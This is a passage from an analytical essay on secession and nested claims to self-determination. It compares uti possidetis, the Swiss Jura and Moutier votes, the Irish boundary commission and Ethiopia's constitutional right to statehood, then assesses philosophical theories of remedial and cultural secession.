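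State practice supports the five jurists' conclusion more than Radan's, but it doesn't establish a duty. The former Soviet republics that formed the Commonwealth of Independent States recognized one another's existing frontiers in its charter, but because they did so by agreement, this is weak evidence that the rule binds a party that refuses. The European Community itself declared on 31 December 1991 that recognizing a Soviet republic did not mean accepting its position in a territorial dispute with another.

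### Mayotte and Somaliland

Mayotte is one of the four main islands of the Comoros archipelago, off the east coast of Africa. In December 1974 France held a vote on independence across the archipelago. About 95% of all voters said yes, but on Mayotte more than 60% said no. France counted the result island by island. When the Comoros declared independence the following July, France kept Mayotte, where a large majority voted in 1976 to remain French.

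Under the rule, all four islands should have left together, because France had governed the Comoros as one territory. The UN General Assembly took this view and, according to Ratner, was still calling on France in 1994 to return Mayotte. Franck and colleagues explain the Assembly's attitude as a defense against colonial powers that tried to carve up territories for their own benefit. Mayotte fits that suspicion, since France decided how to count the votes and kept the island. But a nested people also voted there to stay where it was, much like the Cree in 1995. The rule gives the same result under either description, because it depends only on the boundary.

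The Assembly has not treated every such case alike. Also in 1974, voters in Britain's Ellice Islands chose to separate from the Gilbert Islands, and they later became the state of Tuvalu. Ratner lists this among several plebiscites that divided a colony, and the United Nations accepted the result. One likely reason is that the Ellice Islanders left the colonial power as well as their neighbors. Franck and colleagues say the Assembly has always been reluctant to see colonies divided, and they think it tolerated the exceptions rather than applying a rule. France has kept Mayotte despite the Assembly's objections, and the island has been a French department since 2011.

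Somaliland raises the question of which date's boundaries to use. Britain ruled it as a protectorate until June 1960. After five days as an independent state, it united with the neighboring former Italian colony to form Somalia. Ratner counts this union among the notable exceptions to the rule. In 1991, after a civil war, Somaliland's leaders declared independence within the old British boundaries.

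In 1960 those boundaries were international frontiers. By 1991 there was no province of Somaliland, because Somalia was a unitary state divided into smaller regions. Somaliland's leaders therefore describe their independence as restored, not new. This requires going back 31 years, but Franck and colleagues wrote that independence stops the clock "without setting it back in time". They also conceded that the rule might not apply at all when a unitary state breaks up. Somaliland's claim to the British boundaries is therefore strong only for someone who accepts that the state of 1960 never lost its right to exist. The claim is also ironic, since Somalia was one of the two African states that rejected the 1964 resolution.

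Many people in the eastern districts, especially the Dhulbahante clan around the town of Las Anod, never accepted separation from Somalia. Fighting broke out there in February 2023, and in August local forces drove Somaliland's army from its bases near the town. In 2025 Somalia's government accepted the area as part of a new member state of its federation. When Israel became the first UN member to recognize Somaliland that December, Somaliland did not control Las Anod.

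The old British line assigns these districts to Somaliland, although many of their inhabitants have fought to stay out of it. Their new status also gives them a high-level boundary of their own, which the valley lacked. If other governments recognized Somaliland within the lines on today's map, the same rule would give them a reason to leave the eastern districts out.

### Predictability and border wars

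The main defense of the rule is that everyone knows in advance where the frontier will be. Neighbors don't have to fight to settle it, and an army that seizes land before independence gains nothing in law, because other states will not recognize a line moved by force. Shaw argues that this stability matters most at the "critical moment" when a state comes into being. Pellet thought that former colonies had been wise to adopt the rule and that Europeans would be foolish to dispense with it. He added that states could still change their frontiers by agreement.

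Radan doubts that the rule has prevented much violence. He lists wars in Latin America, including the Chaco War of 1932–35, and several in Africa: Katanga's attempt to leave the Congo, Biafra's to leave Nigeria, Eritrea's long war with Ethiopia and the war in southern Sudan. But these African wars began as attempts to secede, and the rule determines only where the border goes if a secession succeeds. Eritrea and, after Radan wrote, South Sudan became independent within borders that colonial governments had drawn. The list shows that wars happen despite the rule, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

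In his argument about Yugoslavia, Radan cites David Owen, who later helped lead the peace talks. Owen called it a "folly" to hold so unyieldingly to the internal borders, and thought the European refusal to negotiate about them in the summer of 1991 constrained the mediators from then on. Radan also cites Robert Hayden, who argued that when a large part of the population rejects a border, other governments can uphold it only by supporting a war of conquest, in which that population either submits or is driven out. Most of Croatia's Serbs fled or were expelled in 1995, and Bosnia kept its outer border but was divided into two entities.

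The commission cannot have started the war, because thousands of people were already dead when it issued its first opinion in November 1991. It is harder to say whether an offer to move the borders would have shortened the fighting. Such an offer might have satisfied some Serb leaders, or encouraged others to seize more land first. Radan would draw the lines by supervised votes in contested areas and voluntary transfers of population. Armed groups could try to influence such votes by driving people out beforehand, and a fixed line reduces that temptation. The argument that the rule makes borders predictable is therefore stronger than the argument that it brings peace, though predictability is worth less to people who expect to end up on the wrong side of a border.

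### Lines drawn for another purpose

Ratner's central objection is that governments draw international boundaries to separate states and peoples, but internal ones to unify a single state and govern it effectively. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, called the lines between its republics "only an administrative division", and the Communist Party leadership had drawn them without any treaty or public act. When the Soviet government transferred Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, both were part of the same country, so the change had little effect on who ruled the people living there, but when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the transfer determined which state they belonged to.

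Ratner gives the example of Quebec, whose separatists would "have their cake and eat it, too". Canada enlarged the province as part of building the federation, and they want to leave with the added territory. The five jurists' reply, that no border would survive an inquiry into its origins, is a good reason not to reopen old frontiers but a weaker reason to create a new one along a line that nobody chose as an international border.

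An arbitrary boundary can still help people coordinate if everyone knows where it is. The defense of uti possidetis works best when it treats the rule as a convention of this kind, which gives the region the valley because some answer is better than none. On this defense, the region's leaders can't claim that they deserve the valley.

As a convention, though, it changes how governments behave before any secession. In 1994 Serb politicians in Croatia proposed federal units for the country's Serbs within its recognized borders. Radan reports that Croatian opponents rejected the plan because such units could later secede, as Croatia had. Turkey has refused a Kurdish federal unit for the same reason. The five jurists offered minorities a say within the state instead of a right to leave it. But under their rule on borders, only the holders of a province can take land with them, so a government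 that fears secession has a reason to deny minorities a province, which is one of the main forms that such a say can take.

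## Letting each smaller area vote again

Instead of keeping an inherited border, a government can ask the people near it which side they want to live on. In the example of the 100 voters, each round of smaller votes reduced the number of dissenters, but majority rule gave no reason to stop. Switzerland began dividing the canton of Bern this way in 1974, and the rounds did end, at least for a time. When Britain divided Ireland in the 1920s, nobody in the disputed counties got a vote on the border. Ethiopia's constitution went furthest on paper, letting every people form its own regional state or leave the country, but in practice governments decided who could use these rights.

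### Three rounds of voting in the Jura

In 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, the Congress of Vienna gave the mostly German-speaking canton of Bern a mainly French-speaking area in the Jura mountains. Cantons, the member states of the Swiss federation, levy their own taxes and run schools, hospitals, police and courts (Mueller 2021, *The last piece of the puzzle*). By the 1960s a separatist movement, the Rassemblement jurassien, wanted a canton for the whole Jura. Its support was strongest in the Catholic north. The south was also French-speaking, but it was mostly Protestant and preferred to stay in Bern.

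In March 1970 Bern amended its constitution to let the Jura vote in stages, which The Swiss Times' *June 23, 1974 as a historic day* sets out:

1. All seven districts of the Jura would vote on whether to form a new canton.
2. Districts that rejected the result could then vote separately on whether to stay with Bern.
3. Communes (municipalities, the lowest level of Swiss government) along the new border could then choose a side.

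This is close to the method Beran proposed in the 1980s, but the separatists could not choose the territory. The rules set the units and the order of the votes four years before the first ballot. The Rassemblement jurassien also faced a hard choice under them, because it would probably lose the south in the same vote that could win it a canton.

On 23 June 1974 the seven Jura districts voted for a new canton by 36,802 to 34,067, or 51.93%, according to the Musée jurassien d'art et d'histoire. But the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Les dates et votations clés* records a majority in favor in only three districts. If the process had stopped there, the new canton would have included four districts that had voted against it.

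In the second round, on 16 March 1975, the districts of Courtelary, La Neuveville, Moutier and Laufen voted to stay with Bern. Laufen, in the northeast, was now cut off from the rest of the canton. The 1970 amendment allowed it to choose a neighboring canton instead, and after years of legal disputes it joined Basel-Landschaft in 1994. In the third round, in the autumn of 1975, 14 communes along the new border voted one by one. Several communes in the district of Moutier joined the new canton, but the town of Moutier stayed with Bern.

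Dodis' *Irlandisation du Jura*, a diplomatic report from May 1975, described violence, intimidation and boycotts around the votes on a scale new to Switzerland, and compared the quarrel between Catholics and Protestants to the one in Northern Ireland. The website Switzerland Is Yours, a weaker source, puts the majority for Bern in Moutier at only 286 votes, but does not make clear whether it means the town or the district. It also says that a protest there turned into a riot.

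The losers could still appeal. The new canton's government later challenged the votes of 1974 and 1975 before the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, and the Federal Court, but the results stood (Hirter and Lachat, 2025, *Jurassische Beschwerden gegen die Plebiszite von 1974/75*). Creating the canton had also required the consent of the whole country. In September 1978 more than 80% of Swiss voters approved it, as did a majority in every canton, including Bern. The canton came into existence on 1 January 1979 with the three northern districts and the communes that had joined them.

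### Moutier's later votes

In 1998 a small majority in the town of Moutier again preferred Bern. In 2013 the three southern districts voted on whether to form a larger canton with Jura. All three voted no, but the town voted yes. It got its own vote on 18 June 2017 and chose Jura by 2,067 to 1,930, on a turnout of almost 90%.

That September two neighboring communes voted on whether to follow Moutier into Jura. The Local reported that Sorvilier, which would have become an enclave of Jura surrounded by Bernese communes, voted to stay in Bern. Belprahon, practically a suburb of Moutier, also voted to stay, by seven votes.

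In November 2018 the Bernese authorities annulled Moutier's vote because of irregularities, including claims that people had registered in the town only to vote there. Mueller notes that nobody had proved a crime. But the town kept its own electoral register, and there was no way to tell whether the recent growth in registered voters was legitimate. Because the majority was only 137 votes, he thought it prudent to vote again. Some separatists disagreed, since the authorities that annulled the vote belonged to the canton that was about to lose the town.

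Moutier voted again on 28 March 2021, with tighter security, and about 55% chose Jura. Mueller counts seven votes since 1974 on which canton the town should belong to. He has no detailed surveys on why the majority changed, but he thinks changes in who lived there probably mattered more than people changing their minds. The number of French-speaking Protestants, the main group in favor of Bern, had fallen, while the number of French-speaking Catholics had grown.

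Bern and Jura then negotiated the terms of the transfer, and voters in both cantons approved them on 22 September 2024. Moutier approved by 1,567 to 1,221, but several small communes nearby voted against, among them Grandval (60 to 115) and Eschert (56 to 108). In La Neuveville, farther away, 81% were in favor (Canton of Bern, 2024). The neighbors probably had the most to lose from a cantonal border between them and their nearest town, but they had no separate vote on it. If everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in it, they had a stronger claim to a vote than most of the Bernese who outvoted them.

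Moutier, a town of 7,300 people, moved from the canton of Bern to Jura at midnight on 31 December 2025 (blue News, *After historical conflict, Moutier moves from the canton of Bern*, 2025). A Bernese minister had said that the agreement would settle the Jura question for good. Swissinfo reported that a separatist leader at the celebrations told the people of Belprahon not to give up.

### The commune as the lowest unit

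The rounds of voting ended because Swiss law lets communes change cantons but has no procedure for anything smaller. A pro-Bern neighborhood in Moutier could not vote to stay in Bern in 2021, and a pro-Jura street in Belprahon could not vote to join Jura. Like uti possidetis, this stopping rule relies on boundaries that existed before the dispute, but it uses the lowest-level internal boundary, while uti possidetis uses the highest-level one.

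Drawing the border along commune boundaries leaves fewer people on the side they voted against, although the gain from moving a closely divided town is small. By the 2017 count, moving Moutier put 2,067 voters in the canton they wanted and left 1,930 in one they had voted against. Before the move these numbers were reversed, so the number of dissenters fell by 137. Using communes also avoids the work of drawing new boundaries, because each commune already has a boundary, a council and a list of voters.

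There is no reason to think that a commune is more of a people than a district. It matters more that the rules of 1970 fixed in advance the level at which votes would be counted, so neither side could wait for the results and then choose the level that suited it. France could do so when it counted the votes of the Comoros island by island and kept Mayotte.

Fixing the unit in advance is still a political decision. Bern wrote the rules, and the separatists could reasonably object that the second stage was bound to split a region they regarded as one people. Its people had lived under a single bishop and then a single canton, and in 1974 a majority of the whole region had voted yes. A defender of the rules can answer that the south had its own majority, and that nobody can appeal to the votes of a region while refusing to count those of a district. But that answer repeats the valley's argument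 and would apply equally well to a neighborhood, so the smallest unit that gets a vote is set by convention.

The result in a smaller unit also depends more on who happens to be living there on the day of the vote, and the temptation to move people in is stronger. In 2017, 138 newcomers voting for Bern would have reversed the result in Moutier, and eight voting for Jura would have reversed the one in Belprahon.

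A lowest unit also doesn't limit how often people can vote. The 1970 rules prevented a fourth round in 1975, but Moutier voted again in 1998, 2013, 2017 and 2021. These repeat votes look like a failure if a stopping rule is meant to settle a border. They may also explain why the losers accepted the results, because a town that lost had a reason to wait for the next vote.

The rule also depended on a legal order above all the parties. Bern and Jura both belonged to the Swiss federation, and neither could move a border by itself. Voters in Bern had to approve the loss of Moutier, and voters in the whole country had to approve the new canton. Whichever way a commune voted, its people kept the same citizenship, army and federal courts, so a canton could let territory go much more easily than a country could let a province go.

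### Ireland: a border without a vote

Ireland in 1920 had the same nested structure. Most people on the island wanted self-government or independence from Britain. In the northeast, a mainly Protestant unionist population wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, but some districts there had Catholic majorities that wanted to stay with the rest of Ireland. Unionists made the valley's argument against Irish nationalists, and nationalists in the border counties could make it against unionists.

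With the Government of Ireland Act of 1920, the British Parliament made six of Ireland's 32 counties into Northern Ireland, which came into existence in May 1921. No county voted on whether to be in it. Two of the six, Fermanagh and Tyrone, had Catholic majorities, as did Derry city and the southern parts of Armagh and Down, according to The Irish Times' *Many Northern nationalists doubt Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael's commitment* (2025). Religion was a good but imperfect proxy for how people in Ireland would have voted at that time. Six counties were roughly the largest area in which unionists could be sure of a majority.

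The Anglo-Irish Treaty of December 1921 created the Irish Free State in the rest of the island and provided for a commission to redraw the border according to "the wishes of the inhabitants", so far as these were compatible with economic and geographic conditions. O'Shea recounts in *The Boundary Commission report at 100* that Michael Collins, one of the Irish negotiators, expected the commission to transfer Tyrone and Fermanagh to the Free State.

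The clause did not specify how the commission should find out people's wishes or what size of area it should count them by. Counting by county would have transferred all of Fermanagh and Tyrone, while counting Northern Ireland as a whole would have transferred nothing. Blake (1996) notes that the Irish government expected large transfers and the British government small adjustments, while the commission assumed that the existing line should stand unless there were convincing local reasons to change it.

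The three commissioners began work in November 1924. The chairman, Richard Feetham, held the casting vote and in effect decided the result, according to History Ireland's *The Boundary Commission*. The commissioners held no plebiscite. They toured the border towns, examined 585 witnesses and considered 130 written submissions, by the count in Irish Political Review's *The Boundary Commission 1924-25* (2026). They refused to look at 56 boxes of files that the Free State had prepared, because Feetham did not regard them as evidence of what the inhabitants wanted. Hearings can show why people hold an opinion, which a ballot can't, but they can't measure how many people hold it, and they favor groups organized enough to send a delegation.

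The draft award, as given in a companion article in History Ireland, would have moved 31,319 people from Northern Ireland to the Free State, 27,843 of them Catholic, and 7,594 people the other way, 4,830 of them non-Catholic. If religion stands in for preference, 32,673 of these people were on the wrong side of the existing border and 6,240 would have been on the wrong side of the new one, a reduction of about 26,000 likely dissenters. The award would have cut Northern Ireland's population by only 1.8%, according to Centenaries Timeline's *Boundary Commission Report leaked*, and left it with a Catholic minority of about a third.

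On 7 November 1925, London's *Morning Post* published a leaked account of the plan. The prospect of the Free State losing land caused an outcry in Dublin, and Eoin MacNeill, the Irish commissioner, resigned on 20 November. On 3 December the three governments agreed to keep the border where it was and shelve the report, which did not become public until 1969. The National Archives in Britain gives fear of further unrest as the reason. The governments dropped even the modest changes that the commission had found matched local wishes, and many northern nationalists felt that Dublin had betrayed them.

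Northern Ireland held a referendum on the border in March 1973. Almost 99% of those who voted chose to remain in the United Kingdom, on a turnout of 58.7%, according to Linen Hall Library's *Confirming the border*. Most nationalists boycotted it. The vote treated Northern Ireland as a single unit, so Fermanagh and Tyrone could not have left the United Kingdom on their own, however their people voted. The choice of six counties in 1920 had already made the outcome certain.

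### Ethiopia: a right for every people

Article 39 of the *Ethiopia Constitution*, in force since 1995, gives every "nation, nationality and people" an unconditional right to self-determination, including secession. It also defines who holds the right, which international law does not. A people is a group that largely shares a culture or similar customs, a language its members can understand, a belief in a common identity, and a common psychological make-up, and that lives in an identifiable territory that is mostly in one piece.

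A group that wants to leave Ethiopia needs a two-thirds vote in its own council. The federal government then has three years to hold a referendum, which passes by simple majority. No group has completed this procedure. Article 47 gives the same peoples a lesser right, to form their own regional state within Ethiopia "at any time". The required majorities are the same, but the referendum must be held within one year. The new state then joins the federation automatically.

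Ethiopia has more than 80 ethnic groups, and its federation began with nine regional states. If every group with a territory used Article 47 to form its own state, the country would have dozens of them. The south was the obvious place to test this, because the ruling coalition had merged five regions there, with more than 50 ethnic groups, into one without a referendum.

The Sidama, Ethiopia's fifth-largest ethnic group, asked for a state of their own in 2018. The one-year deadline for holding a vote passed in July 2019 without one. Activists tried to declare a state anyway, and more than 20 people died in the violence that followed. The vote took place on 20 November 2019. According to the National Election Board of Ethiopia's *Sidama Referendum*, 1,984,283 people voted for a new state and 30,018 for staying in the southern region.

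These are the final figures. The board first announced 98.5% in favor, then revised this to 97.7% after throwing out the results of 164 polling stations, most of which had recorded more votes than registered voters. The 248,097 discarded ballots could not have changed the outcome even if all of them had been votes to stay. But only one side had campaigned, as the board acknowledged. *Voting for Internal Secession* (2019), by the legal scholar Yonatan Fessha in Verfassungsblog, argued that this reduced the referendum to a ceremony. The result is good evidence that most Sidama wanted a state, but weak evidence of what the minorities among them wanted.

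Those minorities did not get a second vote. The capital, Hawassa, an ethnically mixed city with many Wolayta residents, went to the Sidama state with the rest of the zone. (A zone is the level of government below a regional state, and a woreda, or district, is the level below that.) The electoral board asked for a law to protect other groups, but the Sidama authorities answered that minorities would have the same protections as elsewhere, according to *Referendum in Ethiopia's Southern Region* (Tadesse 2023). The Wolayta of Hawassa could not use Article 47 either, since their homeland is elsewhere and they live among other groups in the city.

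### How the southern region broke up

Thirteen zonal councils, including Sidama's, had asked for states since 2018. The federal and regional governments did not want that many new states along ethnic lines and persuaded most of the zones to accept larger groupings. One group of zones became South West Ethiopia after a referendum in 2021. On 6 February 2023 six more zones and five special woredas voted on whether to form another joint state or stay in the old region. The ballot offered none of them its own state, although several zonal councils had voted for one by more than two-thirds. It had the same defect as the Cree ballot of 1995, because voters could only accept or reject an option that others had chosen.

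The Wolayta had the strongest claim after the Sidama. Their council voted unanimously for a state in December 2018, but the regional council never answered. When Wolayta leaders threatened to declare one themselves in August 2020, federal forces arrested the zone's administrator and others and killed several protesters. The Wolayta council later gave in and joined the larger group. The electoral board annulled the Wolayta vote of February 2023 because of irregularities and reran it in June, when voters approved the new state of South Ethiopia.

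Another member of that state, Gedeo, had lost its land connection to the rest of the region when the Sidama left. It voted to join the state anyway, with 46,749 of its 241,695 valid votes against, according to Addis Standard's *NEBE reports majority vote in favor of new region in recent referendum*. Gedeo had become an enclave because its neighbors voted, whereas Sorvilier, in Switzerland, had itself voted on whether to become one.

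The regress is easiest to see in the Gurage zone. The southern region wanted to keep the zone in a group with its neighbors, but the Gurage council voted narrowly for a state of its own. Four Gurage woredas and the town of Butajira then claimed the same right against the council, rejecting its decision and asking to join the group. Neither claim went to a referendum. In August 2023, after riots and arrests in the zone, the government dissolved the southern region and put what was left of it, including the whole Gurage zone, into a new state called Central Ethiopia. ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence, notes that Central Ethiopia was the only new state created without a vote.

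Ethiopia's constitution therefore defined a people but set no fixed lowest unit. The right belongs to a group, but only a group with a council can start the procedure. The regional government could create, merge and abolish the zones and special woredas that had councils. In 2011 it merged several small peoples into one new zone, and the Konso lost their own woreda as a result and fought to get it back. A government that can decide which units exist can also decide who can vote. The Jura votes avoided this problem because nobody redrew the Swiss communes for them.

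Since then the government has moved to change the right itself, and on 3 December 2026 both houses of the federal parliament approved an amended constitution. The Reporter's *Ethiopia Overhauls 1995 Constitution* cites sources who said that the right to secede is gone. Mereja Media's *Ethiopia constitutional amendment draft would adopt semi-presidential system* reports that members of regional councils who had heard the draft said self-determination short of secession remains. The government had not yet published the text, which takes effect only once it appears in the official gazette, so what will happen to Article 47 is uncertain.

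The old constitution allows changes to Article 39 only if every regional council agrees. Eleven councils agreed, but the twelfth region, Tigray, had no functioning council after its war with the federal government. The upper house ruled that only functioning councils counted, so Tigrayans, who had the most recent reason to want the right, had no say in removing it. A constitutional lawyer quoted in allAfrica's *Govt Approves Constitutional Amendment* doubted that the upper house could narrow the requirement to functioning councils.

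### Comparing the three cases

| | Swiss Jura | Ireland | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest unit | The commune, fixed in 1970 | None; Parliament chose six counties as a block | A people with a council, in zones that governments could redraw |
| Who could call a vote | Bern for the whole Jura; then districts and border communes | Nobody in the disputed areas | The group's council on paper; regional and federal governments in practice |
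| Who enforced the result | Both cantons and the federation, with courts to hear complaints | The British, Irish and Northern Irish governments | The governments that had received the demands |
| What ended the process | No unit below the commune could vote, and both cantons agreed to the transfer | The agreement of December 1925 | Joint states, arrests and force; then the amendment of 2026 |

The Jura shows that repeated votes on a border can stop before they reach the individual voter, which Lincoln's argument gives us reason to doubt. It doesn't show that they stopped because the commune was fixed in advance. Switzerland is rich, votes often and has strong courts, and the stakes were a change of canton. Some 70,000 people voted in 1974, fewer than in one large Ethiopian zone.

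Ireland is weaker evidence about repeated votes because it held none. It does show that a promise to respect the inhabitants' wishes means little if nobody says how to count them. It isn't evidence that votes by county would have brought peace, and the Jura had riots even with votes. County votes would probably have moved Tyrone and Fermanagh into the Free State, leaving large unionist minorities there and a large nationalist minority in Belfast.

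Ethiopia is the hardest case to interpret. A November 2026 allAfrica analysis, *Reexamining Ethiopia's Ethnic Federal Model to Advance Peace and Security*, blames ethnic federalism for much of the country's instability. Fessha agrees that not every group can have a state, and he thinks the prospect of one tempts politicians to demand it for the jobs and money. But he also points out that Nigeria went from three states to 36 and India has created many new ones, and neither is about to break up. In Ethiopia's south, the worst violence over statehood came when governments delayed or refused a vote, not when they held one. The constitution may still be partly to blame, since the groups might not have mobilized if it had promised them nothing. And a country at war, where one party controls nearly every council, is a poor place to test what a right to vote would do under a government that respected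 it.

In these cases the two conditions that might explain the Swiss result also occur together. The Jura had both a fixed lowest unit and a higher authority that the parties obeyed, while Ireland and Ethiopia had neither. The difference between the two conditions matters a great deal for Quebec and the Cree. Canada could in principle write rules like Bern's before any secession and name the Cree communities, or the Cree nation, as units with a vote of their own. Its courts could enforce those rules as long as Quebec was a province. After independence no court would have authority over both Canada and Quebec, and a Cree village's vote to change sides would take effect only if Quebec chose to honor it.

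## Restricting the right to groups with a grievance or a shared culture

Provincial boundaries and Swiss communes determine who gets a vote, regardless of how good a group's case is. Philosophers have proposed two tests that do consider the group's case. The first allows a group to secede only if it has suffered serious injustice. The second requires the group to share a culture that shapes its members' lives. A village whose only argument is that most people there want to leave would fail either test.

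### Injustice as the condition

Allen Buchanan, who has defended the first test since 1991, compares secession to revolution. A group has no general right to break up a state, but it acquires one if the state wrongs it seriously and persistently and leaving is the last resort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recognizes three kinds of injustice:

1. genocide or other large-scale violations of basic human rights
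2. unjust annexation
3. persistent violation of an agreement that gave the group self-government

By 2021 he was considering a fourth, a state's refusal to negotiate self-government with a group that has a reasonable claim to it. The group must also give credible guarantees that its new state will respect everyone's human rights. These conditions apply only to unilateral secession, since a state and a region can always agree to separate.

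Buchanan argues that a state is entitled to its territory because it provides justice to the people who live there, so it can lose that entitlement by persecuting them. The Baltic republics that left the Soviet Union in 1991 qualify because the Soviet Union had annexed them. Kosovo has a claim on the third ground, because Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, destroyed its autonomy in 1989.

Buchanan's test also gives governments a reason to behave well, since no group has a right to secede from a just state. When new states inherit provincial boundaries, governments have a reason to deny a minority its own province. The test removes that reason, because granting a province creates no right to secede, though revoking it could.

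Quebec fails this test because its people have full political rights and a government of their own. Its nationalists can point to the British conquest of the 1760s, but then they have to say how old a grievance may be, a problem Buchanan calls the moral statute of limitations. They can also point to the constitutional changes of 1982, which Canada adopted without the Quebec government's agreement. Those changes left the province with its legislature and most of its powers, so it is hard to call them a persistent violation of an autonomy agreement.

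The Quebec philosopher Michel Seymour proposes a version that is easier to satisfy. *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007) accepts that nations may secede unilaterally only as a remedy for injustice, but argues that every nation has a primary right to govern itself within a state. A state that denies this right commits one of the injustices that justify secession. Quebec might qualify if Canada refused it enough autonomy. But the Cree could then make the same demand of Quebec and leave if Quebec refused. Seymour's version also requires a way to tell which groups are nations, a problem Buchanan's list largely avoids.

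The Cree come closer to qualifying than Quebecers do. Their land was transferred without their consent, and they accuse Quebec of neglecting the 1975 Agreement. Whether the loss of their land counts is uncertain, because the Encyclopedia describes this ground as the taking of territory from a legitimate state, and other governments did not recognize the Cree as one. If it does count, the Cree could use it to leave Canada, which they never asked to do.

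Under Buchanan's test, Quebec had no unilateral right to secede in 1995, so the Cree did not need one of their own to stay in Canada. Their position would have been weaker if Canada and Quebec had agreed on a separation that included the north. Buchanan's conditions do not govern secession by agreement, and the Cree would have had a remedy against Quebec only after Quebec had wronged them. The Cree argued that taking them without their consent was itself the wrong. It would also have broken the Agreement, which comes close to meeting Buchanan's third ground, but that ground requires persistent breaches.

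The grievance test sets no minimum size for a group. A Cree village could qualify if the Cree leadership persecuted it, but not if the leadership merely overruled it, as it overruled several in 1975. The regress ends with the country itself if the country treats its people justly, and otherwise continues down to the smallest group with a serious enough grievance.

### A shared culture as the condition

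Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz start from what people gain when their group governs itself. Instead of defining a nation, Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, list six features that make a group a suitable candidate:

1. It has a common culture that covers many important parts of life.
2. People who grow up in it absorb that culture, which shapes their tastes and opportunities.
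3. Members recognize one another as members.
4. Membership is one of the main facts by which people identify themselves and others.
5. People belong because of who they are, not because of anything they have achieved.
6. The group is too large for everyone to know everyone else, so members rely on shared customs and symbols to recognize one another.

Margalit and Raz call such groups "encompassing groups". Most nations qualify, as do some tribes, religious groups and social classes, but football fans usually don't. Because members' well-being and self-respect depend on how the group is doing, they think it reasonable to let the group decide whether it needs a state.

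They add several conditions. The group must be a substantial majority in the territory, and an overwhelming majority must have wanted a state for a long time. It must want the state to protect its culture and self-respect, so Katanga, a province that tried to leave the Congo, could not claim the right to keep its uranium mines. The new state must also be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights and must take steps to avoid serious harm to other countries.

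French-speaking Quebecers are clearly an encompassing group and make up more than four-fifths of the province's population. They fell short in 1995 because sovereignty did not win a majority, and even a narrow majority would not have been enough. The Cree have the first five features, and at 12,000 people they were too many for everyone to know everyone else. Their own vote was overwhelming. Whether they were a substantial majority in their territory depends on where its boundary is drawn, because the south includes mining and forestry towns where most people are not Cree.

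Even so, the right Margalit and Raz describe does not quite fit what the Cree wanted. A group may choose independence on its own, but it can unite with another state only if that state agrees. So the Cree could have refused to join a sovereign Quebec, but they would have needed Canada's consent to remain Canadian.

Margalit and Raz also reject the simpler principle that any part of a country may refuse to be included in a larger unit, because it doesn't settle which groups count as parts. They ask whether everyone whose surname begins with "g" and ends with "e" would have a veto. The Cree therefore cannot rely on their refusal alone and have to show what kind of group they are.

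If support for independence in Quebec became overwhelming, Quebecers and the Cree could both pass this test while claiming the same land. Margalit and Raz say that numbers matter, which favors Quebecers. But their condition about motives could favor the Cree, because if Quebec insisted on keeping the north for its power stations, its reason would resemble Katanga's.

A single Cree community fails the test because most of its members probably know one another (the average population is about 1,300) and it shares its culture with the other communities. So the regress stops at the Cree nation. Margalit and Raz defend the exclusion of small groups by correctly pointing out that personal acquaintance creates a different kind of relationship, but this does not show that a small group with its own language would gain less from governing itself.

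David Miller holds that nations have a "strong claim" to a state, which becomes a right only if nothing weighty enough counts against it. He argues that nations may need states to protect themselves and to meet the special obligations their members have to one another. He also argues that states work better when they contain a single nation, because the better off will share their wealth only with people they regard as fellow nationals.

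The argument about sharing wealth could support an independent Quebec, but not one that includes the Cree against their will, because the Cree do not regard Quebecers as fellow nationals. The argument about protection is stronger for the Cree, since a small people can lose its culture more easily than a large one. A single community would share in the Cree claim but have none of its own. The weakness of Miller's approach is that both peoples have a strong claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of such claims have not explained how to weigh them against competing ones.

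### Who judges, and which identity counts

Under either test, someone has to decide whether a group qualifies. Margalit and Raz admit that an impartial international tribunal would do this far better than the groups themselves. They leave the decision to the groups because no existing body could enforce a tribunal's rulings, and they have international organizations check that groups respect the limits. But if Quebecers may judge their own case, the Cree may too, and neither group can overrule the other.

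Letting the existing state judge claims is no better. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada had good evidence that Quebecers took a full part in governing the country, but a separatist could fairly object that the federal government appoints the court's judges. In a state that persecutes minorities, the courts are even less likely to find against the government. Buchanan has more recently argued that the right itself depends on whether existing institutions can contain the dangers of secession. This condition guards against false claims, but it may leave a persecuted group without a right because its region has poor institutions.

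Many people also belong to more than one encompassing group, as Margalit and Raz accept. A hunter from a Cree village may think of herself as Cree, Indigenous and Canadian. Horowitz (2003), in *The Cracked Foundations of the Right to Secede*, rejects the analogy between a nation's self-determination and a person's autonomy because groups, unlike individuals, merge and divide over time. Pakistan separated from India in 1947, and Bangladesh separated from Pakistan in 1971.

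Margalit and Raz can reply that they never meant their features as a legal definition, and that the vote shows which identity people want a state for. But both groups in Quebec have the required features, so votes would have to decide between them, and the result again depends on which area's votes are counted.

### New minorities

Donald Horowitz, a political scientist who studies ethnic conflict, thinks a right to secede would do harm even if everyone agreed on who had it. Every region that might secede has minorities of its own. Biafra, which tried to leave Nigeria, had Efik and Ijaw, and Kosovo has Serbs and Roma. He notes that most advocates of secession don't provide for these groups to secede in turn, unless their theories imply an infinite regress of secessions. Conflict may also be sharper in a smaller state, as it was in Bosnia, where three groups faced each other, compared with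 six or seven in Yugoslavia.

Margalit and Raz require a new state to respect its inhabitants' rights, and Buchanan requires guarantees that it will. Horowitz asks why outsiders who could enforce such conditions would not enforce them in the old state, so that nobody needed to secede. One answer is that other governments have more influence over a new state, because they can refuse to recognize it. The European Community attached conditions about minorities when it offered to recognize the Yugoslav republics in 1991, but these did not protect Croatia's Serbs, which weakens this answer.

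Horowitz also makes two arguments specifically against the remedial test. First, by the time a group has suffered enough to qualify, it may be so resentful that it takes revenge on the minorities in its new state. Second, the test rewards people who make their own group's situation worse. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Sikh separatists in Indian Punjab attacked Hindus to provoke attacks on Sikhs elsewhere in India. Buchanan argues that his test encourages states to treat minorities well, but it could also encourage militants to get their own people mistreated. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether a moderate government or an armed movement has more control over events.

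Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make population transfers almost inevitable in practice, although the theorists don't support forcing anyone to move. Horowitz cites a 2000 study that found partition did not prevent later wars. But states tend to divide only after especially bitter conflicts, so it's hard to know what would have happened had they stayed together.

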